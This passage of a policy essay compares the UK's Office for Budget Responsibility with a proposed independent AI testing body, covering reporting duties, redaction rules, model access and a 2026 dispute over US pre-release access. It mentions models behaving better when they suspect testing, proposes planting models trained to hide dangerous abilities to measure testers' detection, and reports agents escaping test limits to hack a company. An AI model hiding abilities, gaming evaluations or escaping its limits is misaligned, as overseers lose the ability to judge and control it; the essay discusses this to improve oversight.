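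In spring 2025, the OBR's forecast for 2029-30 changed from a £9.9 billion surplus to a £4.1 billion deficit before the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, took any action. The New Statesman (2025) complained that the whole political argument then centred on that figure. Reeves closed the gap partly by cutting health and disability benefits. The change was £14 billion, while the average error that the Institute for Fiscal Studies found in borrowing forecasts would be more than £50 billion in today's economy. The OBR itself has written that a forecast giving a single figure for the deficit several years ahead has "virtually no chance of being correct". Cutting disabled people's benefits because of such an uncertain forecast is hard to defend.

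Some of the OBR's technical choices also have political consequences. One is its estimate of the fiscal multiplier, which is how much extra government spending raises demand in the economy. With a low multiplier, the OBR expects spending to produce little growth, and therefore little extra tax revenue, so a chancellor seems to have less room to spend more. The New Economics Foundation, a left-leaning think tank, and the economists Rob Calvert Jump and Jo Michell argue that the OBR's multipliers are too low and fade too quickly.

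The OBR addressed this criticism in its 2026 evaluation. It compared its October 2024 forecast with actual growth in 2025 and found it unlikely that its multipliers had been too low. That is a fair answer for the first year, but one year of data can't show whether the OBR assumes the effects fade too quickly. The OBR has promised to revisit that question when it has more data. Until then, chancellors have to make their decisions using the OBR's view.

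Defenders of the OBR usually reply that ministers write the rules they are judged by and decide how much room to leave for bad news. Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, said that chancellors' decisions, not overreach by the OBR, had caused the "razor-thin margins". Curtice and colleagues compare blaming the OBR to blaming the referee when a team loses a close match. They think the real problem is slow growth, and estimate that the government would collect about £400 billion more in tax each year if the economy had kept growing as it did before the financial crisis.

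Politicians can also change their minds. When Labour MPs rebelled against the benefit cuts in the summer of 2025, Reeves gave up most of the savings, and the OBR could only estimate the cost.

This reply is convincing about who is responsible, because Reeves could have left herself £40 billion to spare, and a £14 billion change would then have been minor news. It is less convincing about how free a chancellor is, because lenders may take a change in the rules as a sign that the government has stopped trying to control its debts. But that pressure comes from owing £3 trillion and would exist without the OBR.

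The remaining objection is to the influence that three people have over uncertain assumptions. Curtice and colleagues suggest adding committee members who would oversee the key assumptions but not work on every part of the forecast. Nearly three-quarters of similar bodies run by a council have at least five council members. A larger committee would spread the influence more widely, but it would still be unelected.

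The objection would apply to AI testing if a test score legally determined whether a company could release a model. The testers' choice of threshold would then be a political decision that looked like a technical one. The objection applies much less to a body that reports its findings and how uncertain they are, and leaves ministers to decide what to do.

### What the OBR's credibility depends on

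The OBR can be wrong by £65 billion and keep its reputation partly because people can eventually compare its forecast with what the government borrowed. It publishes and explains its errors, and outside forecasters have usually made similar ones. An AI testing body would need other ways for people to check its work, such as having another laboratory repeat some of the tests.

The OBR also benefits from having someone to complain to. Before the OBR publishes a forecast, the government may ask it to correct facts, but in 2014 Danny Alexander, then chief secretary to the Treasury, asked for changes that were not factual. Civil Service World's *Treasury criticised by MPs* reports that the Treasury Committee looked into this and criticised it in public. It is a little worrying that a minister tried, but his requests became public, and later ministers know that theirs might too.

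Ministers still see the forecast before the public does, which is a weakness. Curtice and colleagues say someone appears to have briefed selected parts of it to the press before the November 2025 Budget. They would like the OBR to publish its economic forecast before the Budget, as the Dutch forecasters do, so that everyone gets the same information. The Treasury instead decided that the OBR would not publish its full forecast timetable ahead of the spring 2026 statement. Greater secrecy might reduce speculation, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell when ministers are describing a forecast selectively.

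The OBR's funding is another weak point. Laura van Geest, the OBR's most recent outside reviewer, pointed out that a government could undermine an independent body by giving it too few resources, as Haskel reminded MPs at his hearing. No chancellor appears to have tried this with the OBR.

The hardest condition to reproduce would be an audience that can punish ministers for ignoring the findings. Lenders did this within days in 2022, and since then even ministers who dislike the OBR have had a selfish reason to put up with it. If a government ignored a warning about an AI model, no market would react similarly, and the public might not learn that the warning had been right until the model had done some harm. Foreign governments could supply some of the missing pressure if they relied on the tests much more than they do now, because a British minister who interfered would risk losing their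 trust.

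## Writing the duties and publication rules of an AI testing body

Most of the OBR's rules would be easy to reword for an AI testing body, but several of them work because of facts about Budgets and forecasts that are not true of AI models. The table gives six rules, mainly from the *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* and the framework document that HM Treasury wrote that year, with AI versions that would suit either a new public body or a protected unit inside the Cabinet Office.

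| Subject | The OBR's rule | Nearest equivalent for AI testing | What breaks in the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Examine and report on the sustainability of the public finances, taking the government's policies as given | Examine and report on the serious harm that frontier models could do and how well their safeguards prevent it, without saying whether a company should release them | The government publishes fiscal rules for the OBR to report against, but no agreed limits on AI risk |
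| Freedom of method | The Treasury can decide when a forecast is due and what it covers, but not how the OBR makes it | Ministers name the harms that concern them; the body chooses the models, the tests and the scoring | Developers limit the tests in practice, by deciding how much access to give and for how long |
| Appointments | The chancellor needs the Treasury Committee's consent to appoint or dismiss the three people responsible for the forecasts | A minister needs a select committee's consent to appoint or dismiss the people who sign off test results | Many of the best candidates have worked for the companies they would test, or may want to |
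| Budget visibility | The OBR has its own line in the Treasury's request to Parliament for money, and can attach its own memorandum | The same, with a list of gifts and discounts from AI companies | A total reveals little when the cost of testing a model changes so much from year to year |
| Publication | The OBR must publish every report it makes under its main duty and lay it before Parliament | The body must publish a report on every model it tests, with cuts only on grounds listed in law | A Budget stops being secret on Budget day, but a recipe for a weapon stays dangerous |
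| Review | The OBR compares its forecasts with results every year, and an outsider reviews its work at least every five years | The body reports every year on what its tests missed, and outsiders review its work every two years | Nobody can observe directly whether a model that passed was safe |

The word "report" in the first row matters because a body whose only duty was to test models could fulfil that duty and tell only the minister what it found.

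The choice of which models to test also needs protection, because a minister who can't change a score could still prevent an awkward model from being tested. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as it was then called, couldn't test every model, so it chose them by estimated risk. It based this partly on how much computing power had been used to train a model and how many people would be able to use it. These criteria are sensible, and an Act could let the body apply and revise them.

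The Treasury Committee has said that the argument for its veto over the OBR's leaders might apply to other independent bodies with government-appointed chairs. But a veto would not deal with conflicts of interest. In a letter about ARIA's chair and his job at Anthropic, published by the House of Commons, Chi Onwurah asked whether any conflict was too serious to manage by recusal, or stepping aside from certain decisions. For whoever signs off test results, a conflict involving a leading developer should count as too serious, because there are so few of these companies that stepping aside from one company's models would mean missing a large part of the job.

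A separate budget line would settle open questions, such as how many years the £120 million in the October Budget covers. The memorandum would let the body tell MPs in its own words if it had too little money. Under the framework document, Treasury officials can inspect the OBR's records to check its spending, but not the records of its forecasting work. An AI testing body would need the same exclusion for its test records, but this would be harder to maintain because the sponsor department would have good security reasons to want some of them.

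### Judging risk without agreed thresholds

The OBR can compare its forecasts with the government's fiscal rules, but an AI testing body would have no similar standard for its results. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety, and the first was the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds.

Suppose that 5% of untrained people can complete one step in making a toxin, and 15% can with a new model's help. The developer can correctly call this a rise of ten percentage points in one step of many, and a critic can correctly say that the risk has tripled. Unless a threshold has been set, the testers would have to make a political judgement to say which description matters more.

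The testing body could report whether each AI company was keeping to its own risk thresholds. According to the Tony Blair Institute, 16 companies pledged at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024 to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to decide in advance what they would do if a model exceeded them. This approach would need no legislation on thresholds, and it resembles the OBR's job, since chancellors also write the rules they are judged by and have often changed them. But a chancellor needs the Commons to approve new rules, whereas a company can rewrite its policy at any time. The companies' thresholds also differ, so a cautious developer could fail its own strict test while a careless one passed a looser test.

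It would be better for ministers to publish thresholds in a charter that the Commons approves. The Tony Blair Institute recommends keeping them out of primary legislation because the technology changes too fast. The harder problem is to set a threshold without also dictating how to test for it. If the charter set a maximum score on a particular virology exam, ministers would in effect be choosing the exam, and developers would know what to train their models for. The charter could instead describe the harm in ordinary language, for example that a model should not get an untrained person much further towards a biological weapon than a search engine would. The AI Safety Institute already had a suitable kind of test in 2024, the human uplift evaluation, which compares what people can do with a model against what they can do with existing tools such as internet search.

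"Much further" still needs a number. The least bad arrangement is probably for the body to propose one and explain it, and for ministers to accept or change it in public. That could take years. In the meantime, the body could report how a model compares with earlier ones and with its developer's own policy, which is much more than the public gets now.

### When to report

The chancellor normally gives the OBR ten weeks' notice of a forecast. Outside testers of an AI model may get more than 20 working days before its release, less than a week, or no time at all. If the body reported only on fixed dates, many of its reports would describe models that people had been using for months.

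Events would therefore have to trigger most of its reports. The fiscal lock, under which the OBR can report without a request from the chancellor, is a useful precedent. For AI, the obvious trigger is the release of a frontier model, whether or not the body has tested it. If it hasn't, the report could state in one sentence that the company did not provide the model. A serious incident should also trigger a report.

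Updates are harder to handle, because developers change their models and safeguards after release. The fiscal lock adds small measures together, and a testing body should do the same with updates. Otherwise a developer could release ten minor updates and end up with a very different model that nobody had retested.

The institute published on Mythos within six days of its announcement, so a limit of ten working days for a first summary would be reasonable. A yearly report on general trends could keep a fixed date.

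Each report would also need to state exactly which version of the model the testers examined, which safeguards were switched on and how long the testers had. The OBR gives similar detail about its data. According to its *Headline news*, the economy forecast it published in March 2026, before taking account of new policy measures, used average interest rates from the ten working days to 22 January. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* similarly asks evaluators to specify the configuration they tested, along with their purpose, methods and uncertainty. It also tells them to withhold details that would enable misuse or spoil the test.

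### Checking a tester's record

If the OBR forecasts borrowing badly, the public accounts eventually show it. Mistakes in AI testing can be harder to detect. Another team can repeat a test that found a model will help someone make a nerve agent, but a finding of no danger is harder to check. A year without a disaster proves little, because it may only mean that nobody dangerous tried to use the model. A disaster might not prove the testers wrong either, if the developer had changed the model since the test.

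A reassuring result may be misleading. Models often suspect that they are being tested, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in most of the institute's runs, and may behave better as a result. Testers may also spend too little. According to MLex, a regulatory news service, the institute has warned that cheaper evaluations can underestimate what models can do.

The most informative check would be for an outside team to secretly train a few models to hide a dangerous ability and mix them in with the ones the testers receive. The proportion that the testers catch is their detection rate, which affects how likely it is that a model that passes has a serious weakness. Suppose that 30 in every 100 new models have a serious weakness, and that the testers catch 60% of these and never raise a false alarm. They would pass 12 models with a serious weakness and the 70 without one, so 12 of the 82 models that pass, or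 about 15%, would have a serious weakness. If the testers caught 90%, the share would fall to 3 of 73, or about 4%.

These numbers are invented, and planted weaknesses may be easier or harder to find than real ones. Even a rough detection rate would be more useful to a reader than the word "independent".

An easier check is for the body to record, before each release, the probability that outsiders will publicly defeat the model's safeguards within 90 days. After about 30 releases, anyone could see whether events it had rated 10% likely happened about 10% of the time.

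The body should also have to keep its test transcripts, the full records of what a model did. The AI Security Institute generates thousands of these, and its *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025) describes its early attempts to analyse them systematically. A transcript can show whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability, because it refused, or because the test was faulty. Later reviewers could reread old transcripts with better tools.

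The OBR's model of outside review would suit an AI testing body, except for its timetable. *External review of the Office for Budget Responsibility* (Page, 2014) reported to Parliament three years after the OBR's Act. A review of the institute at the same stage would have come this year. Five years between reviews would be too long, because several generations of models could be released in that time. Finding reviewers would be harder than it was for the OBR, because many qualified people work for the developers. Staff from other countries' institutes are the best alternative.

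Finally, the law should require the testers to report their own accidents. The institute did so voluntarily last summer, but its successors may be less candid without a legal duty. According to Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, the institute also stopped all relevant activity, and is now restricting internet access in its tests and monitoring them as they run.

### Replacing the bond market

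An Act can't give AI testing an audience as powerful as the bond market, but it can make silence awkward.

Anyone who receives a safety recommendation from air accident investigators must reply within 90 days, saying what they have done or why they have done nothing. A similar rule for AI could require the developer and the minister each to publish a reply within 30 days. Customers would then know which developers had ignored a finding. Large buyers of AI models, including the government, are probably the nearest equivalent to bondholders in the OBR's case. MPs would expect a department to justify buying a model after a bad report.

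A practice from the OBR's hearings would be even easier to adopt. The chair of the Treasury Committee typically begins by asking whether anyone withheld information from the OBR or pressed it to change its conclusions. MPs could start asking AI testers both questions now, about companies as well as ministers.

### What the institute publishes now

In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute said it would publish "a select portion" of its results and keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests. It would also restrict information that was proprietary, sensitive or related to national security. It did not explain who would select the results for publication, or how.

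The AI Security Institute has published more since then. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* aggregated results from tests of more than 30 models to show general trends, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). In 2026 it also published results for named models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step cyber-attacks from start to finish.

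But there is no public list of what the institute has tested. Google DeepMind let it test Gemini 3 before release, and an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan (2026) declined to answer in *Artificial Intelligence* in January, saying the government gave no "running commentary" on which models it was testing or had access to, because of commercial and security sensitivities.

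A company can reasonably object if the government reveals that the company has a model nearly ready for release, but that objection no longer applies once the model is out. Without a list, outsiders cannot work out what share of the results stays secret. The refusal also fits badly with one of Burnham's proposed guardrails for AI, which, according to the Prime Minister's Office, is that governments and the public are told about the risks.

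Medicine had a similar problem when disappointing results from drug trials went unpublished. Leading medical journals responded by refusing to publish trials that researchers had not registered at the start. An AI testing body could keep a similar register, entering each test when the work began and publishing the entry when the developer released the model, or after a year if the model was still unreleased. This is the cheapest reform discussed here, and the institute could adopt it now if its minister agreed.

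### Who may redact, and on what grounds

The OBR also handles secrets, and its rules for doing so are better than its website's security was. The Office for Budget Responsibility's *Memorandum of understanding* with three departments sets out these rules. The edition cited here predates the fiscal lock. Officials may not withhold information from the OBR on the grounds that it is sensitive. They may advise on how to handle it, and the OBR considers the advice. The Treasury gets the final version of each report 24 hours before publication, and the OBR makes no changes after that.

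Ministers and officials can see the OBR's drafts some days before a Budget, but the OBR publishes the names of those who did, except junior officials. Those who see drafts may correct facts, but the OBR does not want their views on how it describes its conclusions. In the two weeks after publication, the OBR's non-executive members review any messages that staff thought improper, and can raise concerns with the Treasury's most senior official or the Treasury Committee.

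These rules are good because they don't rely on ministers behaving well. Ministers can ask for anything, but their requests leave a record. However, the memorandum is not legally binding, so an AI testing body would need the most important rules written into its Act. It would also need to apply them to developers, who have at least as much reason as ministers to want softer wording.

The body should decide what to cut from its published reports. The clearest reason to cut a passage is that it would help someone cause serious harm, for example by giving the exact prompts that defeated a safeguard. The body must also be able to keep its test questions secret, since a developer that knew them could train a model to do well on them. Trade secrets are harder to judge, because a company can call almost anything commercially sensitive, so the developer should have to explain how a passage would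 help a competitor. The body should accept this reason for cutting details of how a model was built, but never for cutting findings about how dangerous the model is.

The Act should state explicitly that embarrassment, a forthcoming announcement and the developer's share price are not valid reasons for withholding findings, because these are the reasons people will actually have.

Ministers need some power to withhold findings themselves, since the testers may not know that a finding would expose an intelligence source. The Freedom of Information Act has a workable model, in which a cabinet minister can sign a certificate that national security requires secrecy and a tribunal can review it. For AI testing, the certificate should identify particular passages, and the body should have to disclose that it exists. Occasionally the overall finding may be too dangerous to release, for example if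 a model already in public use is good at designing pathogens. A certificate could then delay the whole report, but only for a fixed period.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. Since 2025 it has also announced within about a week that it has found a flaw, naming the product and the deadline but not describing the flaw. A 90-day limit would also suit most redactions in an AI test report. Some passages, such as a recipe for a toxin, would have to stay secret indefinitely, but someone should have to renew the decision to withhold them.

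Every cut also needs a log entry recording who asked for it, who agreed, on what grounds and when it expires. Most of the log could be public. If developers had requested 40 of the year's cuts, 35 of them to protect trade secrets, MPs would know to ask about the trade secret claims.

### Closed annexes and cleared committees

The simplest way to publish a dangerous finding is to split it between a public report and a closed annex. The report would state what kind of harm the model could help with, how serious that harm would be and how confident the testers were. The annex would contain the prompts, outputs and method, and would go to the model's developer, the National Cyber Security Centre and a short list of named officials.

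Britain has a similar precedent in the annual reports on the centre that examined Huawei's telecoms equipment for security flaws. An oversight board chaired by the head of the NCSC published them for several years. The 2019 report severely criticised Huawei's software engineering without explaining how to break into the equipment.

The testing body should always keep the annex separate from the system that publishes the report, given how easily outsiders accessed the OBR's forecast in November 2025. On publication day it could also release the annex's cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file. An altered file would produce a different code, so a reviewer could check years later that the annex was the original.

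Somebody outside government has to read the annexes, or the body could hide its own mistakes in them. The Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) is the natural candidate, because its members come from both Houses and see secret material about the intelligence agencies. Parliament would have to extend the ISC's remit to AI testing. The ISC would read the annexes and the full log, while an ordinary select committee dealt with everything public. If the ISC thought a cut was unjustified, it could say so publicly but could not publish the passage.

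The committee's independence is limited. The prime minister nominates its members and can require it to leave out material that would harm the agencies' work, though it must disclose the omission in its reports. Its report on Russian interference reached Downing Street in October 2019 but was not published until July 2020, after an election and a long delay in appointing a new committee. So the committee should review what the testing body withheld after publication, and the body should never need the committee's approval to publish.

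### An invented case: a week before release

The following case is invented. On a Tuesday, testers discover that a large developer's new model will help almost anyone attack the control systems of a waterworks if they phrase the request in a certain way. This phrasing works in 31 of 40 attempts. The developer plans to release the model the following Tuesday. On Friday, the responsible minister is due to announce that the same company will build a data centre in the north of England, and she wants the finding kept quiet. She also has a reasonable argument that publicity might encourage people to look for the weakness.

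Suppose first that the testers work in a directorate. By Tuesday evening the director has told the developer, the NCSC and the minister's office. On Wednesday the developer promises a filter to catch the dangerous requests, and the minister's office tells the director not to tell anyone else. On Thursday the director still submits a short draft statement for clearance, but nobody clears it. On Friday the minister makes her announcement, while the testers try the filter and find that the method still works in 6 of 40 attempts.

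Over the weekend the director complains to the department's permanent secretary, who sympathises but points out that ministers decide what the department publishes. On Monday the minister phones the company's chief executive and asks for a two-week delay, which he promises to think about. On Tuesday the company releases the model and says, truthfully, that the AI Security Institute tested it beforehand, and the institute cannot correct the impression this gives.

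Now suppose the testers work for an OBR-style body with the rules described above. Tuesday is much the same, except that the body's chief evaluator signs the finding. On Wednesday the minister asks for silence and the body logs her request. The developer has until Thursday evening to correct facts and propose cuts. It wants the body to remove the prompts, the mention of waterworks and the success rate. The body agrees to remove the prompts and, on the NCSC's advice, the mention of waterworks, but it refuses to remove the success rate.

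On Friday the minister makes her announcement and the testers get the same result with the filter. The minister considers signing a national security certificate, but decides against it after her officials warn her that the body would have to publish that she had signed it and that the Intelligence and Security Committee would read whatever it covered. The body finishes its report over the weekend. Early on Monday it sends the final text to the minister and the developer, who can no longer change it.

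The report comes out early on Tuesday, before the release. The public learns that the model gave serious help with attacks on essential services, that a filter had cut the success rate from 31 in 40 to 6 in 40, and that the method will stay secret for up to 90 days. The company can still release the model, but its customers know about the problem. The company and the minister have 30 days to reply in public. If the company had brought the release forward to Thursday to avoid the report, the body could have published a one-page notice at once.

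The minister's argument about publicity is fairly weak, because outsiders can't use the model before its release and so gain very little from knowing that it has a fault. The danger begins on release day, and the company can avoid it by delaying the release until it has a better filter. If the model were already public, her argument would be much stronger, and the body should then usually give the developer time to fix the fault before publishing its findings.

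The OBR-style body's openness may lose it access to later models. The developer, embarrassed on release day, may decide not to hand over its next one. It is entitled to refuse as long as cooperation is voluntary, and the body's next report on the company would then be only one sentence long.

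## Getting access to models

Ministers and departments hold nearly all the information the OBR needs, and they cannot easily refuse to provide it because the law entitles the OBR to ask for it. The AI Security Institute relies on the voluntary cooperation of private companies, most of them American. Even if Parliament gave a testing body its own board, a secure budget and a duty to publish, a handful of chief executives could still prevent it from testing models before release.

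### What companies provide and what they gain

The arrangement dates from the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, where leading developers agreed to let governments test new models before release. The agreement was political, so companies faced no penalty for ignoring it. In 2024 the institute was unable to get access to some developers' models, according to Rowe in *MPs on AI*. The Commons science committee wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused access, and Greg Clark, who chaired the committee, repeated the call in comments that WiredGov published. The present government has leaned towards withholding such information, and in January 2026 Narayan would not tell MPs which models the institute could use.

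Cooperation improved after 2024, at least with the largest American companies. The model normally stays on the developer's computers, and the testers send it questions over a connection that the developer can switch off. Access can also go well beyond an early look at the finished product. In September 2025 OpenAI described giving the institute unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with the safeguards removed, and the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations for danger. If testers have only the finished product and it fails to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, they can't easily tell whether it lacks the knowledge or its safeguards blocked the answer.

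Companies gain a lot from giving the institute access to their models. OpenAI said the institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, which it used to improve its safeguards. Some of the institute's knowledge of weapons is secret, so no company could buy the same test from a consultant. A company can also tell customers that a government has tested its model, and it stays on good terms with ministers who might otherwise regulate it and whose departments buy its products.

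These benefits could shrink. The American government now runs its own tests, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri see growing competition for the institute from other public bodies and from American non-profits. Companies would probably still face the same risks, because a test can delay a release or reveal something embarrassing.

Many Chinese developers publish open-weight models, which the institute can download and test without asking permission, but only once the models are public.

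### The interruption of autumn 2026

Anthropic let the institute test its Mythos model in April 2026, but the American government was taking more control over who could use such models. In July it was dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). Bloomberg reported that at one point that year the government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

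In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham about it in the Commons. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* quotes Burnham's reply, which was about the risks and benefits of AI in general. The Cabinet Office said that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week.

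The model Anthropic had withheld was probably Mythos 5.1, which it offered only to a set of American organisations. On 22 September Anthropic released another model, Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Burnham met President Trump at the United Nations in New York the same day.

Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, and a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan 2026), the US said it wanted to secure its own systems before its partners received the models. A senior official told Politico that "this has been our policy with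 every new frontier model". The institute tested GPT-6 Astra early, so either American testers had already finished with it or the policy was looser than the official suggested.

Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Opus 5.5 was the second model in a month that Anthropic had not submitted to the institute. The institute could use Opus 5.5 like any other customer once it was on sale, so it lost only the chance to find faults before release and any special access Anthropic would have given it. The other case, Mythos 5.1, was more serious because the institute could not buy that model. Anthropic considered it too sensitive to sell widely, and models of that kind are the ones a government most needs to understand.

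The American argument had some merit, because a model that is very good at finding security flaws could do a lot of damage if it leaked before anyone had fixed them. But Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners, and the institute had handled the first Mythos in April.

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind and that developers could again give the institute early access. Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately commented, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. Anthropic had withheld a model before the Politico report, so the institute probably went without early access to Anthropic's models for longer.

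### What ministers' influence was worth

It is unclear who secured the reversal. British ministers and diplomats are the obvious candidates, since they had strong reasons to press for it and Burnham had met Trump less than three weeks earlier. The companies may have lobbied too. Anthropic had said publicly that it was working with the American government to widen access "as quickly as possible".

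The White House might also have relented without much persuasion. It had asked for a delay pending an American review, which would have ended eventually. The administration was also becoming more interested in AI safety, and on 9 October Trump's new AI task force told developers to report security incidents involving their models. Ministers deserve some credit if they helped, but the episode is poor evidence that only a body inside government could have regained access.

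The chair of an OBR-style body in the same position could not have raised the matter with the president or offered anything in return. The fiscal lock works by embarrassing a chancellor who has to answer to Parliament, but neither Anthropic nor the White House answers to MPs.

An independent UK testing body could have published a notice, on the day Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, that the company had not provided the model for testing. Instead, the public learned this from a newspaper. The notice would have come at an uncomfortable time for Anthropic, which expected to start marketing its shares to investors within weeks. Anthropic would still almost certainly have put the White House first, because the American government had already shown that it could stop the company from releasing models abroad.

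Ministers could still have helped an independent body get access to models. Governments lobby for many organisations they don't run, and Burnham would have wanted British testers to have access whether or not they worked for him. He might have tried less hard, though, if the body had recently embarrassed him.

A minister trying to win back access through diplomacy also has a strong reason not to annoy the companies or Washington. If the institute had found something alarming about an American model in the first week of October, its minister would have been tempted to withhold the finding until negotiations ended. There is no evidence that this happened, but a testing body that can publish without permission would remove the temptation.

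### The committee's report of November 2026

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November, just over five weeks after the news that access was back. The second of the ten gaps it lists is the lack of legal powers to access models, and the third is the lack of independent verification of safety claims.

The committee was right to separate the two. A developer could hand over a model for two weeks of testing without disclosing how it trained the model, what went wrong along the way or how it uses the model internally. Testers would know how the model behaved in their tests, but would have to take the company's word for the rest of its safety claims. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, gave an example when he questioned Burnham on 30 November. According to Byrne's transcript, he said Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence in an outside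 evaluator's published work on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

Burnham had just told the committee chairs that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, and could be "potentially embedded within the AI labs". This would go well beyond the present arrangement. An embedded expert could see a model months before release and might notice problems that no outside test would reveal. But the expert would also depend on the company for access and most of their information, and might come to share its views.

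Several of the other gaps also concern access. The committee wants stronger controls on what companies do with models before release, including training them and using them internally. The institute's pre-deployment testing can miss this stage, because a company may have been using a model on its own research for months before testers see it. This matters more now that companies are, as the institute has warned, using AI to build their next models. The committee also found that developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before release, and that nobody in Britain has the power to stop a release.

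The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made recommendations on all ten gaps and set out five broad approaches, including a legal duty on developers to prevent harm and an international convention on AI safety. It warned that each would fall short on its own, and asked for a strategy explaining how existing and new laws would fit together. It also said that the institute's work had relied on voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and that both "must be protected and strengthened". The committee therefore wants to add legal powers without losing that cooperation. This is sensible, but its success depends heavily on how Parliament writes the powers.

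### Options for legal powers

The most direct option is to require every developer of a frontier model to provide it for testing a fixed time before release, say 20 working days. The law would have to define a frontier model, probably by the computing power used to train it or by what it can do, and either definition would need regular updating. It would also have to specify the kind of access, because a duty to "provide the model" might give testers only the finished product with every safeguard switched on. The EU's AI Act deals with this by letting the European Commission demand access through a company's own interface or by other technical means, including the source code, and fine a company that refuses.

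A duty to provide every model could leave a small body with more models than it had time to test. It would be better to make developers notify the body of each forthcoming model and provide the ones it asks for.

Information notices are more flexible. The body would write to a company to demand particular documents, answers or tests by a deadline. British regulators already have similar powers. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom, the communications regulator, can require an online platform to let it watch an algorithm working in real time, and it can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. The Competition and Markets Authority can make the largest technology companies carry out a specified test. Notices could also cover models that a company uses internally and never sells. But the body has to know what to ask for, which is another reason to require notification.

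The government could instead make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK. It regulates medicines in roughly this way, except that a medicine has to pass. An AI developer might only have to provide its model on time, whatever the testers found, so the testing body would not have to decide which models were safe enough to sell. The threat of losing British customers would give developers a strong reason to comply. But the country might get new models late or not at all, and the condition would do little about an open-weight model that anyone can download from abroad.

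A milder version would apply only to what the government buys. Departments could refuse to use a model unless its developer had given the institute proper access. Ministers could probably do this through procurement rules, without an Act on AI. It would not affect developers with no interest in government work, but the big American companies are interested. This looks like the best place to start.

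The remaining option is to give the power to a minister, who would use it at the testing body's request. Under the Investigatory Powers Act, a minister can order a communications company to maintain certain technical capabilities, but a senior judge must approve the order. A similar arrangement for AI would keep the testers out of legal disputes with companies whose engineers they work with every week. It would also make an elected politician responsible for any dispute with the US government.

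A minister who is courting a company's investment might do nothing. The Act should give the minister a short deadline, perhaps ten working days, to issue the order or publish a refusal with reasons. If the minister missed the deadline, the body could publish its request. National security might justify delaying publication in a few cases, but the refusal should still go to the Intelligence and Security Committee at once.

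This combination fits an OBR-style body better than giving it the powers directly, because once the body can give orders to companies, people will reasonably ask which elected politician answers for its decisions.

### The limits of UK law

Most developers of the most advanced models have their headquarters in the United States or China, which the committee describes as "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". This is slightly too pessimistic, because Parliament can make laws for any company that does business in Britain, and the leading American developers have British customers. OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in London, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters there, so a British court could fine them and collect the money.

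The law is much harder to enforce against a company with nothing to lose in Britain. In October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for ignoring a request for information. 4chan had already sued Ofcom in an American court, and it refused to pay. A small foreign developer could likewise ignore an information notice about its model, and a Chinese one certainly could.

Britain is a small part of the market for every large American developer, which limits its leverage even over companies that obey British law. If a hypothetical developer earned £50 billion a year, £2 billion of it from the UK, a fine of 10% of its worldwide revenue would be £5 billion, or two and a half years of UK sales. The company might leave rather than pay, so the threat of such a fine is weaker than it looks. A company would be more likely to stay and comply if compliance were less burdensome, which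 is an argument for asking only for what the tests need.

The hardest limit on access is the American government. In early 2025 the Home Office reportedly ordered Apple to provide a way into its customers' encrypted backups. Apple withdrew its strongest encryption from British customers rather than weaken it. That August the American director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. Britain had the legal power to make the demand and Apple had shops all over the country, but American pressure still seems to have been decisive.

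A legal duty might have helped a little in September 2026. Because the White House had only made a request, Anthropic could have replied that British law required it to share the model. But the White House could then have turned its request into an order, and an American company that has to break either British or American law will break British law. Powers over developers can therefore help when a company is reluctant to share a model, but they are nearly useless if the American government is determined to prevent it.

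An agreement with Washington would help more with that problem than any clause in an Act. The two countries' institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024, so there is a precedent for testing at the same time rather than making Britain wait its turn. Only ministers could negotiate such an agreement, and they might struggle. *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI* (Stan, 2026) mentions press reports suggesting that the White House does not want the G20 to write new rules for AI. An arrangement between two governments' testers would be a much smaller commitment than new global rules, so it may have a better chance.

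### Whether the institute should become a regulator

Pressure for regulation was growing before the White House intervened. On 4 September Chi Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents had escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ten days later the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new AI Bill. Its chair, Alex Sobel, wanted a single AI regulator "with the teeth to ensure enforcement", according to the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). By late October the institute was "treading a delicate path", according to the introduction to Taylor's *The UK's AI Security Institute* (2026).

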